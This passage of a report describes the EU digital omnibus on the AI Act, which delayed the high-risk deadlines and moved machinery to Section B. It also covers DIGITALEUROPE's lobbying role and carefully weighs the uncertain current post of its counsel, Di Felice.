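Parliament and Council kept the delay in the same package as the other changes and reached a deal on the whole omnibus in May 2026. The omnibus entered into force on 27 July, six days before the original deadline. The high-risk requirements now apply from 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for Annex I products, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The first date is 40 months after the AI Act entered into force, and the second is 48 months after, the minimum DIGITALEUROPE had requested in October 2023.

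The May agreement also moved machinery to Section B. DIGITALEUROPE's *AI Omnibus Trialogue* (2026) said this would save a typical small or medium-sized manufacturer up to €600,000 in the first year. That figure is a maximum, so the usual saving may be much smaller. Bonefeld-Dahl, the director general, called the result "Draghi 1, Red Tape 0", a reference to Mario Draghi, the former Italian prime minister who wrote a report on Europe's competitiveness for the Commission.

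Medical devices stayed in Section A. DIGITALEUROPE criticised this because the Commission had itself proposed in December 2025 to move them, and because 95% of Europe's medical technology companies are small or medium-sized. That proposal was part of a separate health package, so the omnibus did not rule out a later move.

DIGITALEUROPE was right that the deadline would put pressure on the negotiators, but the move of machinery shows that this pressure did not prevent all substantial change. It is hard to tell how much of the result DIGITALEUROPE caused, because the Commission had proposed the same dates before the February paper and many other associations wanted changes to Annex I. Di Felice's own contribution is even harder to establish.

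### His position since February 2026

The paper of 16 February 2026 is the latest dated document known to list Di Felice at DIGITALEUROPE. His European Internet Forum profile was still online in July 2026 and described him as Policy and Legal Counsel, but it is undated and may have been outdated by then.

Some of DIGITALEUROPE's web pages no longer name him, or never did. In July 2026 the page for its February 2024 GDPR paper gave only his colleague Béatrice Ericson as a contact, although the paper lists them both (DIGITALEUROPE, 2024). In October 2026 the pages for two papers on the omnibus proposals did not list him either. Staff may have removed his name because he had left or changed jobs, or they may have chosen to show only the specialists. DIGITALEUROPE had also left him off a cybersecurity paper in December 2024, when he was certainly still Counsel.

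He held the post until at least mid-February 2026. There is no known announcement of a departure, a successor or a new job, but it is uncertain whether he still holds the post in December 2026.
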